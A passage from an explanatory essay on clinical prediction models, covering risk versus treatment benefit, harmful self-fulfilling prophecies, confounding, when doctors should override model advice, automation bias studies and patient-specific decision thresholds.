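Behzad and colleagues applied the procedure to pairs of models for five data sets popular in fairness research, which covered subjects such as reoffending, income and credit but not clinical risk. Each pair's predictions quickly became almost identical. The researchers also showed that if one model is accurate for a large enough minority group, reconciling it with models that are inaccurate for that group improves those models' predictions for the group.

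In medicine, the main obstacle is likely to be a shortage of patients with known outcomes, as it is for multicalibration. The patients must also come from the place where doctors will use the model. A model from Malmö and one from Rome may each be accurate for patients in its own city, but only outcomes from Leuven can show which is more accurate there. The guarantee also allows the models to keep disagreeing about a share of patients just below α. With α at 5%, that could be nearly one patient in twenty, and patients with rare combinations of characteristics are the most likely to be among them.

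## Why a high risk is not the same as a benefit from treatment

Even if every model gave a patient the same, correct risk, her doctor would still not know how much a treatment would help her. A risk estimate predicts one outcome, but the decision depends on the difference between her outcomes with and without the treatment. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* therefore calls risk predictions descriptive and treatment effect predictions causal. The weights in a risk model are not meant to show how altering a predictor would change a patient's risk.

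### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Write Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it, with 1 for an event and 0 for none. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because each patient only ever has one of them. Y without a subscript is the outcome that actually happens under whatever treatment the doctors give. For patients with characteristics x, this gives three quantities:

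- risk under current care: P(Y = 1 | x)
- risk if untreated: P(Y₀ = 1 | x)
- benefit of treatment: P(Y₀ = 1 | x) − P(Y₁ = 1 | x)

An ordinary prediction model estimates the risk under current care. If doctors treated a share e of these patients, and chose them without regard to anything else that affects the outcome, that risk is a mixture:

P(Y = 1 | x) = e × P(Y₁ = 1 | x) + (1 − e) × P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

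Suppose patients with a certain infection have a 30% risk of dying if untreated and a 10% risk if treated, and doctors treat 90% of them. Their risk under current care is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%. Patients with another infection have a 12% risk with or without the treatment. A perfectly calibrated model predicts a 12% risk for everyone, although the treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points for the first infection and does nothing for the second. If a hospital withheld the treatment from all these patients because their predicted risk was low, the risk for those with the first infection would rise from 12% to 30%.

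Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) describe a real case of this kind in *The risks of risk assessment*. Researchers built models to predict the risk of death from pneumonia so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma. These patients had done well because hospitals had often given them intensive care, so sending them home would probably have led to more deaths than the model predicted.

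QRISK3 has a milder form of the problem. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so a person's score may be low partly because similar people later started taking statins. The score then understates their risk without a statin, which is the risk that matters for deciding whether to start one.

Fitting a model only to treated patients does not solve this either. EuroSCORE was built entirely on data from people who had heart surgery, so it can't predict what would happen to a patient who declined the operation. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 studies included only patients who had received the treatment, but the stated main purpose of 11 was to help decide whether to start it.

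### When the patient at lower risk gains more

Suppose a doctor knows two patients' untreated risks. One patient has a risk of 20%, and a drug would cut it by a tenth. The other has a risk of 10%, and the same drug would cut it by half. The drug would lower the first patient's risk by 2 percentage points and the second's by 5. If the doctor treated only patients with a risk above 15%, the second patient would go untreated despite having more to gain. Decision thresholds based on harm and benefit rest on the assumption that treatment is equally helpful to every patient who would otherwise have the event, which is not true here.

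The patients at highest risk gain most from a drug if it cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A scoping review, *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, describes how Dorresteijn and colleagues used this assumption for the statin rosuvastatin. They estimated each person's benefit by multiplying their risk from an existing model by the average relative risk reduction in a trial. If the drug cuts risk by a quarter, a person with a 20% risk gains 5 percentage points and a person with a 4% risk gains 1.

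Side effects affect whether a patient benefits overall, even if treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (Kent, Rothwell and colleagues, 2010) describes two invented trials of a treatment that cuts the risk of the disease outcome by a quarter but causes serious harm in 2 of every 1,000 patients a year. Over five years, the harm adds 1 percentage point to everyone's risk.

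| Patients | Share | Risk untreated | Risk treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, typical | 75% | 4% | 4% |
| Trial 1, high risk | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Trial 1, all | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Trial 2, typical | 75% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Trial 2, high risk | 25% | 30% | 23.5% |
| Trial 2, all | 100% | 9% | 7.75% |

For a patient with an untreated risk r, the net gain is 0.25 × r minus 1 point, which is zero at a risk of 4%. The treatment would appear to work in both trials, but three quarters of the patients in trial 1 gain nothing, and three quarters of those in trial 2 are worse off. The average gain of 1.25 points in trial 2 is correct for a patient at the average risk of 9%, but no patient in the trial has that risk.

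This happens because risk is usually skewed, with a minority of patients having most of the events. Kent and colleagues report that in large trials, the quarter of patients at highest risk often have 5 to 20 times as many events as the quarter at lowest risk. The typical patient's risk and benefit are then both well below the average.

The Danish trial DANAMI-2 seems to be a real example. It compared two treatments for a heart attack, opening the blocked artery with a catheter and dissolving the clot with drugs. *Personalized evidence based medicine* (2018), a later review from Kent's group, reports that the results looked consistent across groups such as men and women. Such groups differ in only one characteristic, so their average risks are often similar. When researchers later divided the patients by a risk score that combined several characteristics, the catheter procedure lowered mortality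 compared with drugs by about 10 percentage points in the high-risk quarter and not at all in the rest. They did this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but the pattern is what we would expect when risk is skewed.

Targeting treatment by risk also requires accurate risk estimates. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* reports 132 evaluations of cardiovascular models on new data, at decision thresholds of half the event rate, the event rate and twice the event rate. Using the model did no harm at any of the three thresholds in only 22 evaluations (17%), where harm means doing worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. Recalibrating the models made harm considerably less likely.

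### Choosing patients by predicted benefit

If risk is an imperfect guide to benefit, a doctor could try to predict the benefit directly. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) did this with data from 10,672 people in two randomised trials, which assigned each person to a systolic blood pressure target of below 120 or below 140 mmHg. It used a causal forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree is built to split patients into groups in which the treatment has different effects, whereas an ordinary decision tree groups patients with similar outcomes. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) gives an invented example of a tree in which a treatment prevents 3 events per 100 women over 65 but causes 2 per 100 men with a systolic pressure below 140 mmHg.

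The researchers then compared two rules for choosing who gets the lower target. Treating people with a systolic pressure of 130 or more reduced cardiovascular events over three years by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while treating people with a predicted benefit above zero reduced them by 9.36 points. Inoue reports a similar result when the first rule used a cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure.

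An advantage this large is hard to believe. The researchers estimated that 78.9% of the people with a pressure of 130 or more benefited from the lower target. If those people gained 9.36 points on average, like everyone with a predicted benefit, the other 21.1% must have lost about 27 points for the group's average gain to be 1.65. A lower blood pressure target is very unlikely to cause cardiovascular events in more than a quarter of any large group within three years. Otherwise, the large gains must have been mostly in people with lower blood pressure, which would also be surprising.

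Random error in the predictions could produce such a gap. Suppose a treatment lowered everyone's risk by 2 points, and the predicted benefits had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The people with a positive predicted benefit would have an average prediction of 4.8 points, but their actual benefit would be 2 points, the same as everyone else's. To avoid this, researchers must measure the benefit in people whose data were not used to develop the prediction model. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa call for validation in future research.

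The idea that people at the highest risk don't necessarily benefit most from treatment has better support than the figure of 9.36. Inoue also describes a study that used British and Japanese biobanks to test whether obesity and smoking raise disease risk most in people with a high genetic risk. The correlation between genetic risk and the size of these effects was mostly weak or negative. The data were observational, but they give no reason to expect that the people at highest genetic risk would gain most from losing weight.

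#### Why predicted benefits are hard to check

We can compare a predicted risk with what happened to the patient, but not a predicted benefit, because nobody sees both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person. Even a perfect trial leaves the individual effects undetermined. If 20% of untreated patients and 10% of treated patients have the event, the treatment may have prevented the event in 10% of patients and caused it in none. The trial would give the same results if the treatment prevented the event in all 20% who would otherwise have had it and caused it in another 10%.

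Researchers can still check the average benefit in a group by taking trial participants with a predicted benefit of about 5 percentage points and comparing the event rates of those who got the treatment and those who did not. The comparison needs many patients. With 200 in each arm and event rates of 5% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so the trial could barely distinguish a benefit of 5 points from none.

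Showing that two groups benefit differently is harder still. *Personalized evidence based medicine* estimates that detecting a difference in effect between two equally sized groups takes at least four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The review also cites a study of 109 treatment questions in which the effect differed significantly between men and women in only eight. About five would be expected by chance alone. For most treatments, it is probably safer to base a decision on a well-calibrated risk combined with the trial's average proportional effect than on a benefit predicted from one trial.

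### How an accurate model can do harm

A model that ranks patients well can make their treatment worse, and its measured performance may then improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre wants to reserve it for patients likely to live long enough to make it worthwhile.

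1. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 and 50 of them are alive after six months. A model fitted to these records predicts survival of 70% and 50%, and its AUC is 0.60.
2. The centre starts giving radiotherapy only to patients with a predicted survival above 60%, which excludes everyone with a fast-growing tumour.
3. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In this example, only 30 of the 100 patients with such tumours survive without it. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so 70 of those patients survive as before.
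4. The centre tests the model again. Survivors and non-survivors are now easier to tell apart, and the AUC has risen to 0.70.

Among the next 200 patients, 20 more die within six months, and the usual measure of discrimination has improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. "Harmful" here refers only to survival, not to the side effects that the untreated patients avoid. In practice, doctors follow similar logic in small cell lung cancer when they use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

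The proof covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the single predictor each have two values. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they follow its threshold strictly, so one group gets the treatment and the other doesn't. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither group has a survival rate of exactly 0 or 100%. If doctors treat the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment doesn't worsen the outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall.

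This happens because only one group's treatment changes. If everyone received the treatment before, the group with the poor outlook loses it and does worse. If no one received it before, the group with the good outlook gains it and does better. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, so a rising AUC doesn't show whether the change harmed or helped patients. The result holds however well the model ranked patients at the start.

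In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. Their proof does not cover hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, or models with many predictors, which is the usual situation. It shows that a good AUC after deployment cannot by itself establish that a model is safe, but it does not show how often real models cause this kind of harm.

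#### A successful model that looks wrong

The opposite happens when doctors use a model to choose high-risk patients for a treatment that works. Suppose 100 people have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and nobody takes a preventive drug. A model that predicts these risks has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their risk to 20%.

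| Use of the model | Group whose treatment changes | AUC before | AUC after | Result in 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from those with a poor outlook | Survival falls from 50% to 30% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 20 more deaths |
| Give a preventive drug to those at high risk | Heart attacks fall from 40% to 20% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 fewer heart attacks |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the model that led to 20 deaths and might withdraw the one that prevented 20 heart attacks.

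A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the cancer model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% now survive. The usual response is to recalibrate the model, but that would make matters worse. The updated model would predict 30% survival, matching the new outcomes, and give the centre an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group, either the treatment stayed the same or it does not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. This is too strong if patients care about anything besides the predicted outcome. If the centre had instead withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have remained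 perfectly calibrated. A hundred patients would also have avoided the side effects of radiotherapy that did not improve their survival.

### Updating a risk after treatment has started

The same problem arises when a doctor updates one patient's risk. A man starts taking blood pressure tablets when his estimated risk is 12%. A year later the tablets have lowered his blood pressure, and the same equation gives him 8%, which is at best his risk if he keeps taking them. If his doctor prescribes the tablets only above 10%, he no longer qualifies for them. But if he stops, his blood pressure and estimated risk will probably rise until he qualifies again.

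Including the treatment as a predictor and then changing the entry from "yes" to "no" can give a misleading estimate of the treatment's benefit. Van Geloven and colleagues show this using PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. It gives a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11% for a woman who smokes, has a systolic pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure tablets, but 8% for the same woman without the tablets.

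The tablets are unlikely to be raising her risk. Doctors prescribe them to people who have had high blood pressure in the past, and past high blood pressure, which PREDICT does not include, also leads to heart disease. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Invented numbers can reproduce PREDICT's two figures with tablets that cut everybody's risk by a fifth:

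| Past high blood pressure | Events in women on tablets | Events in women not on tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| No | 12 of 200 (6%) | 105 of 1,400 (7.5%) |
| All | 132 of 1,200 (11%) | 120 of 1,500 (8%) |

The tablets help in both rows, but they look harmful in the totals because most of the women who take them have the worse history. Both 11% and 8% are correct event rates, so a model can be well calibrated for women on and off tablets and still lead to dangerous advice about stopping the tablets.

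Joint models can handle a treatment that changes the marker, but the researcher has to build the change in. Papageorgiou, Mokhles and colleagues (2018), in *Individualized Dynamic Prediction of Survival under Time-Varying Treatment Strategies*, studied 467 patients with congenital heart disease who had had surgery on the pulmonary valve. Doctors tracked the pressure difference across the valve, and 65 of the patients later had another operation, after which the pressure difference dropped sharply. For a patient reoperated at time ρ, a simple version of their trajectory is

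m(t) = level + slope × t + R(t) × [drop + change in slope × (t − ρ)]

where R(t) is 0 before the operation and 1 afterwards. The joint model's equation for the event rate also gets an extra term, ζ × R(t), which allows the operation to change the risk of death in ways the pressure difference does not capture. The link α between marker and risk can also differ before and after the operation. Without these additions, the model would treat a pressure difference that surgery has lowered like one that was always low.

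The researchers can then calculate a patient's survival under different plans, such as no further operation, an operation now or an operation later. The patient and surgeon want to know how survival differs between these plans. But surgeons chose which patients to reoperate on, so a difference could also arise because they avoided operating on the frailest ones. The predictions show the effect of the operation only if the model includes everything that influenced both the surgeons' choices and survival.

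### Predicting under a stated treatment plan

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers of a model for treatment decisions first state the options it is meant to compare, and then estimate the risk under each. For a plan a, such as "no statin for ten years" or "start a statin today", the target is

P(Yₐ = 1 | x)

instead of P(Y = 1 | x). The simplest data come from a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets which option. A researcher can fit an ordinary prediction model to the trial and read off the risks with and without treatment. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients whom doctors see, so developers usually need observational records and stronger assumptions.

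Suppose a woman on tablets wants to know her risk if she stops, but her record doesn't show whether she had high blood pressure in the past. In the blood pressure table, 1,000 of the 1,200 women on tablets had it and 200 did not. The event rates for untreated women are 15% with that history and 7.5% without it, so her risk if she stops is (1,000 × 15% + 200 × 7.5%)/1,200, or 13.75%. That is a rise from 11%, whereas the ordinary model predicts a fall to 8%. If her record did show her history, the doctor could use the relevant row of the table.

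This calculation depends on three conditions that the data can't fully confirm. The first is exchangeability, which requires that among women with the same recorded history, those on and off tablets don't differ in other ways that affect their risk. If doctors also prescribed tablets more often to women with a family history of strokes, 13.75% would be too low. The second is positivity, which requires some women with each recorded history to have followed each plan. If every woman with past high blood pressure had taken tablets, the table would have no untreated rate for them. The third is consistency, which requires the treatment in the data to be the one under consideration. Most women off tablets may never have taken them, and stopping after ten years might not have the same effect as never starting.

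Adding more predictors does not always help, because some may be consequences of the treatment or habit being studied. In a study of more than 17 million British adults, a model for death from covid-19 gave smokers a lower risk than non-smokers whose other characteristics were the same. Those characteristics included lung disease, which smoking causes, so the comparison left out part of smoking's harm. Van Geloven and colleagues report that policy-makers at first thought smoking was protective, and that France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. The researchers who built the model had warned against treating it as evidence about causes.

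Estimating risk under a treatment plan that extends over time can also introduce immortal time bias. To estimate the ten-year risk without a statin, a developer might keep only the people who never started one. But someone who has a heart attack in year one has had little time to start, while someone who stays well for eight years has had many chances. Excluding the later starters therefore removes people who had stayed well until then, which raises the estimated risk. The correct approach keeps each person's data up to the day they start a statin and then corrects for the fact that starting is related to risk.

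Suppose such a model predicts a 13.75% risk without tablets for women who now take them. Researchers can't test this prediction against the 8% event rate among women off tablets, because the two groups have different histories. They first have to reweight the women off tablets so that their histories match those of the women on them, which relies on the same three conditions. A model that passes this test could still fail the ordinary calibration check, and PREDICT could pass the ordinary check even if its predictions are wrong for women who stop treatment.

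## Whether a rule that works on average should decide the single case

A doctor may have a model that predicts risk under each treatment plan, is well calibrated at her hospital and has improved patients' average outcomes there. She must still decide whether to follow its recommendation for the woman in front of her, knowing that another good model might have recommended the opposite. The case for following the model is a short argument:

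1. Over all the patients the rule covers, following it gives better expected results than the alternatives.
2. This woman is one of those patients, and the doctor knows nothing further that bears on her outcome.
3. Therefore the doctor should follow the rule for her.

Barreñada and colleagues see no reason for scepticism about using models in decisions, even though models in their ovarian tumour experiment gave the same woman very different risks. They regard a model-based strategy as justified if it is useful for the population, for instance because it is cost-effective. A model's net benefit already reflects the errors in its individual estimates. If that benefit is still higher than that of the alternatives, a doctor who can't tell which estimates are wrong won't improve on the model's results by ignoring some of them.

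An older objection is that averages have no bearing on a single case. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of doing so. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, discussed this objection in a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, and later answered it with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, using the example of Russian roulette. Someone forced to play once would not think the choice between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five was arbitrary just because the event is unique. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, concludes that nobody has significantly improved on his defence of applying group probabilities to individuals.

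The roulette example works because the player knows nothing else about the revolvers. Doctors usually know more about a patient than the model does.

### Facts outside the model

Meehl also gave the best-known exception. A formula based on a professor's habits predicts that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he broke his leg this morning. The formula doesn't include broken legs, which are too rare to have influenced it, and anyone who knows about the leg should override it.

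The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a judgement of probability should use all the relevant evidence a person has, a principle he called the requirement of total evidence. The formula may still be right about professors with these habits in general, but it is the wrong guide to this professor for anyone who knows about his leg.

In medicine, the missing fact is often a newer result. Suppose a model used an examination from six weeks ago to estimate a 4% risk that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant, and her hospital refers women to a cancer surgeon when the risk reaches 10%. A new scan then shows fluid in her abdomen, which the model does not include. If such fluid is five times as common with malignant tumours as with benign ones among women like her, her odds rise from 4:96 to 20:96, a risk of 17%, so she should see the cancer surgeon. If the new result is instead a later reading of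 something the model does include, such as the blood marker CA125, her doctor can enter it and recalculate, as long as the model's weights also suit later readings.

The further the estimate is from the threshold, the stronger the new evidence must be. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.12 raises a patient's risk from 9% to 10%, but raising it from 2% to 10% takes a ratio of 5.4. A broken leg would be strong enough evidence at almost any distance. A doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell may not be, and usually nobody has measured its likelihood ratio. The impression may also duplicate evidence the model already uses, since patients with bad blood results tend to look unwell.

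A fact missing from the model may already be known. In the invented cohort of 400 patients, following model A at a 12% threshold works better than treating everybody or nobody, but it leaves a woman who has only the second predictor untreated, although 15% of patients like her have the event. If her notes record that predictor and her doctor knows its effect, the rule's better average results no longer support leaving her untreated.

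### Too many exceptions

The usual reply is that doctors will think they have found an exception too often. Suppose a rule gives the right yes/no recommendation for 80% of patients. A doctor who overrode a random fifth of its recommendations would be right for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, she does better than the rule only when it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. Since the rule is wrong for only one patient in five, she needs good evidence for each override.

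Historically, people have predicted less accurately than rules. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the judgements of clinicians and other experts with predictions from a formula or other fixed procedure. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the human predictions were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The pattern also held for experienced judges. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, where one might expect them to discover a rare, decisive fact that the formula omits.

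Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that a decent formula will often beat a doctor's own judgement, which is usually the realistic alternative to the rule. It doesn't show whether a doctor who follows the formula with rare exceptions would do better than the formula alone, because comparing judgement with formula across all cases doesn't test that policy.

### When doctors disagree with a good model

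A better model can improve a doctor's decision only when it disagrees with the doctor. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors do not know how to use advice that conflicts with their own view, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* compared a model's predictions with doctors' decisions to discharge patients from intensive care. The model and the doctors agreed on 84.5% of 1,986 patient-days, mostly that the patient should stay. Doctors discharged patients on 209 of those days, including 120 when the model had predicted that the patient was not ready. Patients discharged against the prediction were 2.2 times as likely to have an adverse outcome within 72 hours as patients the model had predicted to be ready (95% interval 1.1 to 4.9). The predictions therefore contained information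 about risk that the doctors' decisions did not fully reflect. This doesn't prove the discharges were mistakes, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared with another day in intensive care, or whether another patient needed the bed.

Physicians can also gain surprisingly little from a better adviser. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

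Results like these have led some researchers to argue that doctors should stop checking AI in some tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical tasks by 2030, and think a doctor who corrects a better AI is likely to make its results worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, in which pairing people with AI improved results where people alone were better than the AI but worsened them where the AI alone was better. Two of the four have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

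Reviews of clinical studies report similar findings. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI rarely make up fully for each other's weaknesses. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, and they call the evidence highly uncertain.

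Doctors may still add something, for two reasons. First, people may need practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in the meta-analysis that Emanuel's essay cites, and argues that most gave too little attention to whether participants could learn from experience with the AI. Second, people and AI make different mistakes. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which pooling diagnoses from both worked best, because one was often right when the other was wrong. But pooling differs from giving one doctor a veto, and this study also used written cases. When a doctor and an AI read the same text, an experiment can show which weighs the facts better, but the doctor has no chance to notice a broken leg that the AI doesn't know about.

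### When doctors accept bad advice

The opposite error is automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. A doctor with this bias would follow the formula and predict that the professor will go to the cinema despite the broken leg.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They handled three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. When the AI was wrong about a condition, clinicians who saw its predictions chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 62% without AI.

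The clinicians could read each patient's history, current drugs and physical examination, while the model had used only the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographics. The clinicians were still less accurate with the model's help. However, the analysis left out the model's correct predictions, which may have improved decisions, so it does not show that the model did harm overall.

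A study of mammograms found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. An AI that is wrong this often would probably lose a radiologist's trust over months of use, so these figures can't be applied directly to practice.

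Doctors may also fail to notice that a treatment isn't working. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups, and in another it did nothing for either. The physicians trusted the classification in both experiments, although the available information contradicted it, and in the second they did not realise that the treatment was useless.

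Other studies found a weaker bias. In computational pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found pure automation bias, errors that people would probably not have made without the AI, in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make these errors more severe but not more frequent, although the study may have had too few errors to detect a change in frequency. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. But the radiologists and hospital clinicians above were experts doing familiar work, so expertise does not reliably protect against the bias.

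The same group of physicians can both trust wrong advice and distrust correct advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 23.9% of the wrong outputs from an AI agent that used tools and showed its reasoning, and distrusted 4.6% of the correct ones. With a non-agentic version, they trusted 27.4% of the wrong outputs and distrusted 52.9% of the correct ones. The 52.9% figure rests on only 37 cases of distrust, because that version gave far fewer correct outputs. Still, the way the AI worked seems to have affected distrust of correct outputs much more than trust in wrong ones.

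The experiments therefore support letting doctors override the model in limited circumstances. A doctor who can name a relevant fact that the model leaves out has a reason to override it, particularly if the fact's effect is large and well known. A general feeling that the number is wrong is much weaker evidence. But a strict rule against overriding would be a mistake, because it would leave nobody to correct the model when it is plainly wrong.

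### Patients with different priorities

Whether a rule gives better results also depends on what counts as better. A 5% threshold implies that missing a case is 19 times as bad as intervening unnecessarily, and a 10% threshold implies that it is 9 times as bad. Patients can reasonably disagree about these ratios, which aren't medical facts.

Two people might both have a 7% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. One nursed a parent after a stroke and would accept 19 unnecessary courses of statins to avoid missing one person who needed the drug. The other dislikes taking daily tablets and would accept only 9. Among 100 people with this risk, 7 need the drug and 93 do not. If each unnecessary course counts as a loss of 1, treating all 100 gains 40 by the first person's values (7 × 19 − 93) and loses 30 by the second's (7 × 9 − 93). The first should therefore take the statin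 and the second should not, even though the model's 7% estimate is correct for both.

A single threshold of 10% would leave the first person untreated, and one of 5% would have the second taking tablets unnecessarily. Both can use the same model's estimate and apply their own thresholds. The model then has to be useful at each of those thresholds, and a decision curve can show whether it is. A model that helps at a threshold of 10% may do worse than treating everybody when the threshold is 3%.

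Barreñada and colleagues conclude that an estimated risk is never personalised, but that a decision based on it can be if the doctor and patient decide together. They can therefore hold both that average benefit justifies a model-based strategy and that AI should inform care, not dictate it. The average benefit gives a hospital reason to provide the estimate, but it doesn't measure how much a particular patient minds a side effect.

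It also gives doctors a role that does not require predicting better than a machine. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. The association stresses human connection as well as clinical judgement. The experiments on overrides cast doubt on clinical judgement as a check on AI, but they don't test whether doctors can help a patient work out what matters most to her.

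A common threshold may be fairer than a personal one when other people's interests count as well as the patient's. If a hospital has one free intensive-care bed, a patient who wants it very much may be taking it from someone who needs it more. A public health service also has to consider what else it could do with the money.

### When an equally good model would have decided otherwise

In the invented cohort, a woman with only the first predictor would get treatment under model A but not under the equally good model B, which her hospital uses. If she goes untreated and has a stroke, has the hospital wronged her?

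She objects that nothing about her explains the decision. The hospital may have chosen model B because it was cheaper or came with the record software. But she had no particular claim to a decision by model A. If the hospital had chosen A, the patients with only the second predictor would have had the same objection. Any threshold also leaves some patients just below it, and their bad luck isn't necessarily an injustice.

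The complaint is stronger if the hospital could easily have avoided the problem, for instance because it had both models and the outcomes to compare them. It is also stronger if she can't escape the model. If every hospital in the country used model B, a second opinion would not help her. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, but is a serious concern when the same system shuts the same people out of many opportunities.

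Averaging the models or drawing lots are two possible answers. Their effects in the invented cohort, at the 12% threshold, are easy to calculate:

| Way of deciding | Patients treated | Events among them | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone, or model B alone | 200 | 40 | 0.045 |
| A coin toss whenever A and B disagree | 200 on average | 40 on average | 0.045 |
| The average of both estimates | 300 | 55 | 0.054 |

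Averaging gives the woman the correct estimate of 15% and does as well here as a model that uses both predictors. More generally, the Brier score of averaged predictions is never worse than the average of the models' Brier scores. But somebody still has to choose which models to include, and adding a third could move her estimate back below the threshold. Singh and Castillo also note that combining models makes the result harder to explain, which matters to someone who wants to know why she was refused treatment.

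A coin toss gives every patient the models disagree about the same chance of treatment, but in this cohort it is no better than picking one model. These patients all have a 15% risk and should get the treatment, so a coin toss would leave half of them untreated for no benefit. A lottery makes more sense when there isn't enough treatment for everyone who would benefit equally. Singh and Castillo note that the people affected by such decisions often dislike randomisation.

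Human review is one possible answer, and some AI systems already hand uncertain cases to a doctor. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this by hiding the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and telling clinicians that the model had deferred to them. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and 62% when they worked without AI, although the difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

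Doctors also differ, so a review can make the woman's treatment depend on who is on duty instead of which model the hospital bought. A review addresses her complaint better if the reviewer finds the second predictor in her notes or asks how she feels about taking a tablet every day, because the decision then rests on something about her.

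## What deployment in clinical care requires

A reviewer can identify a fact the model left out only if the hospital's software shows which facts the model used. Someone has to request this feature when the hospital buys the tool. Most other safeguards for a single patient also depend on decisions made before any doctor sees a score.

### What a buyer can find out

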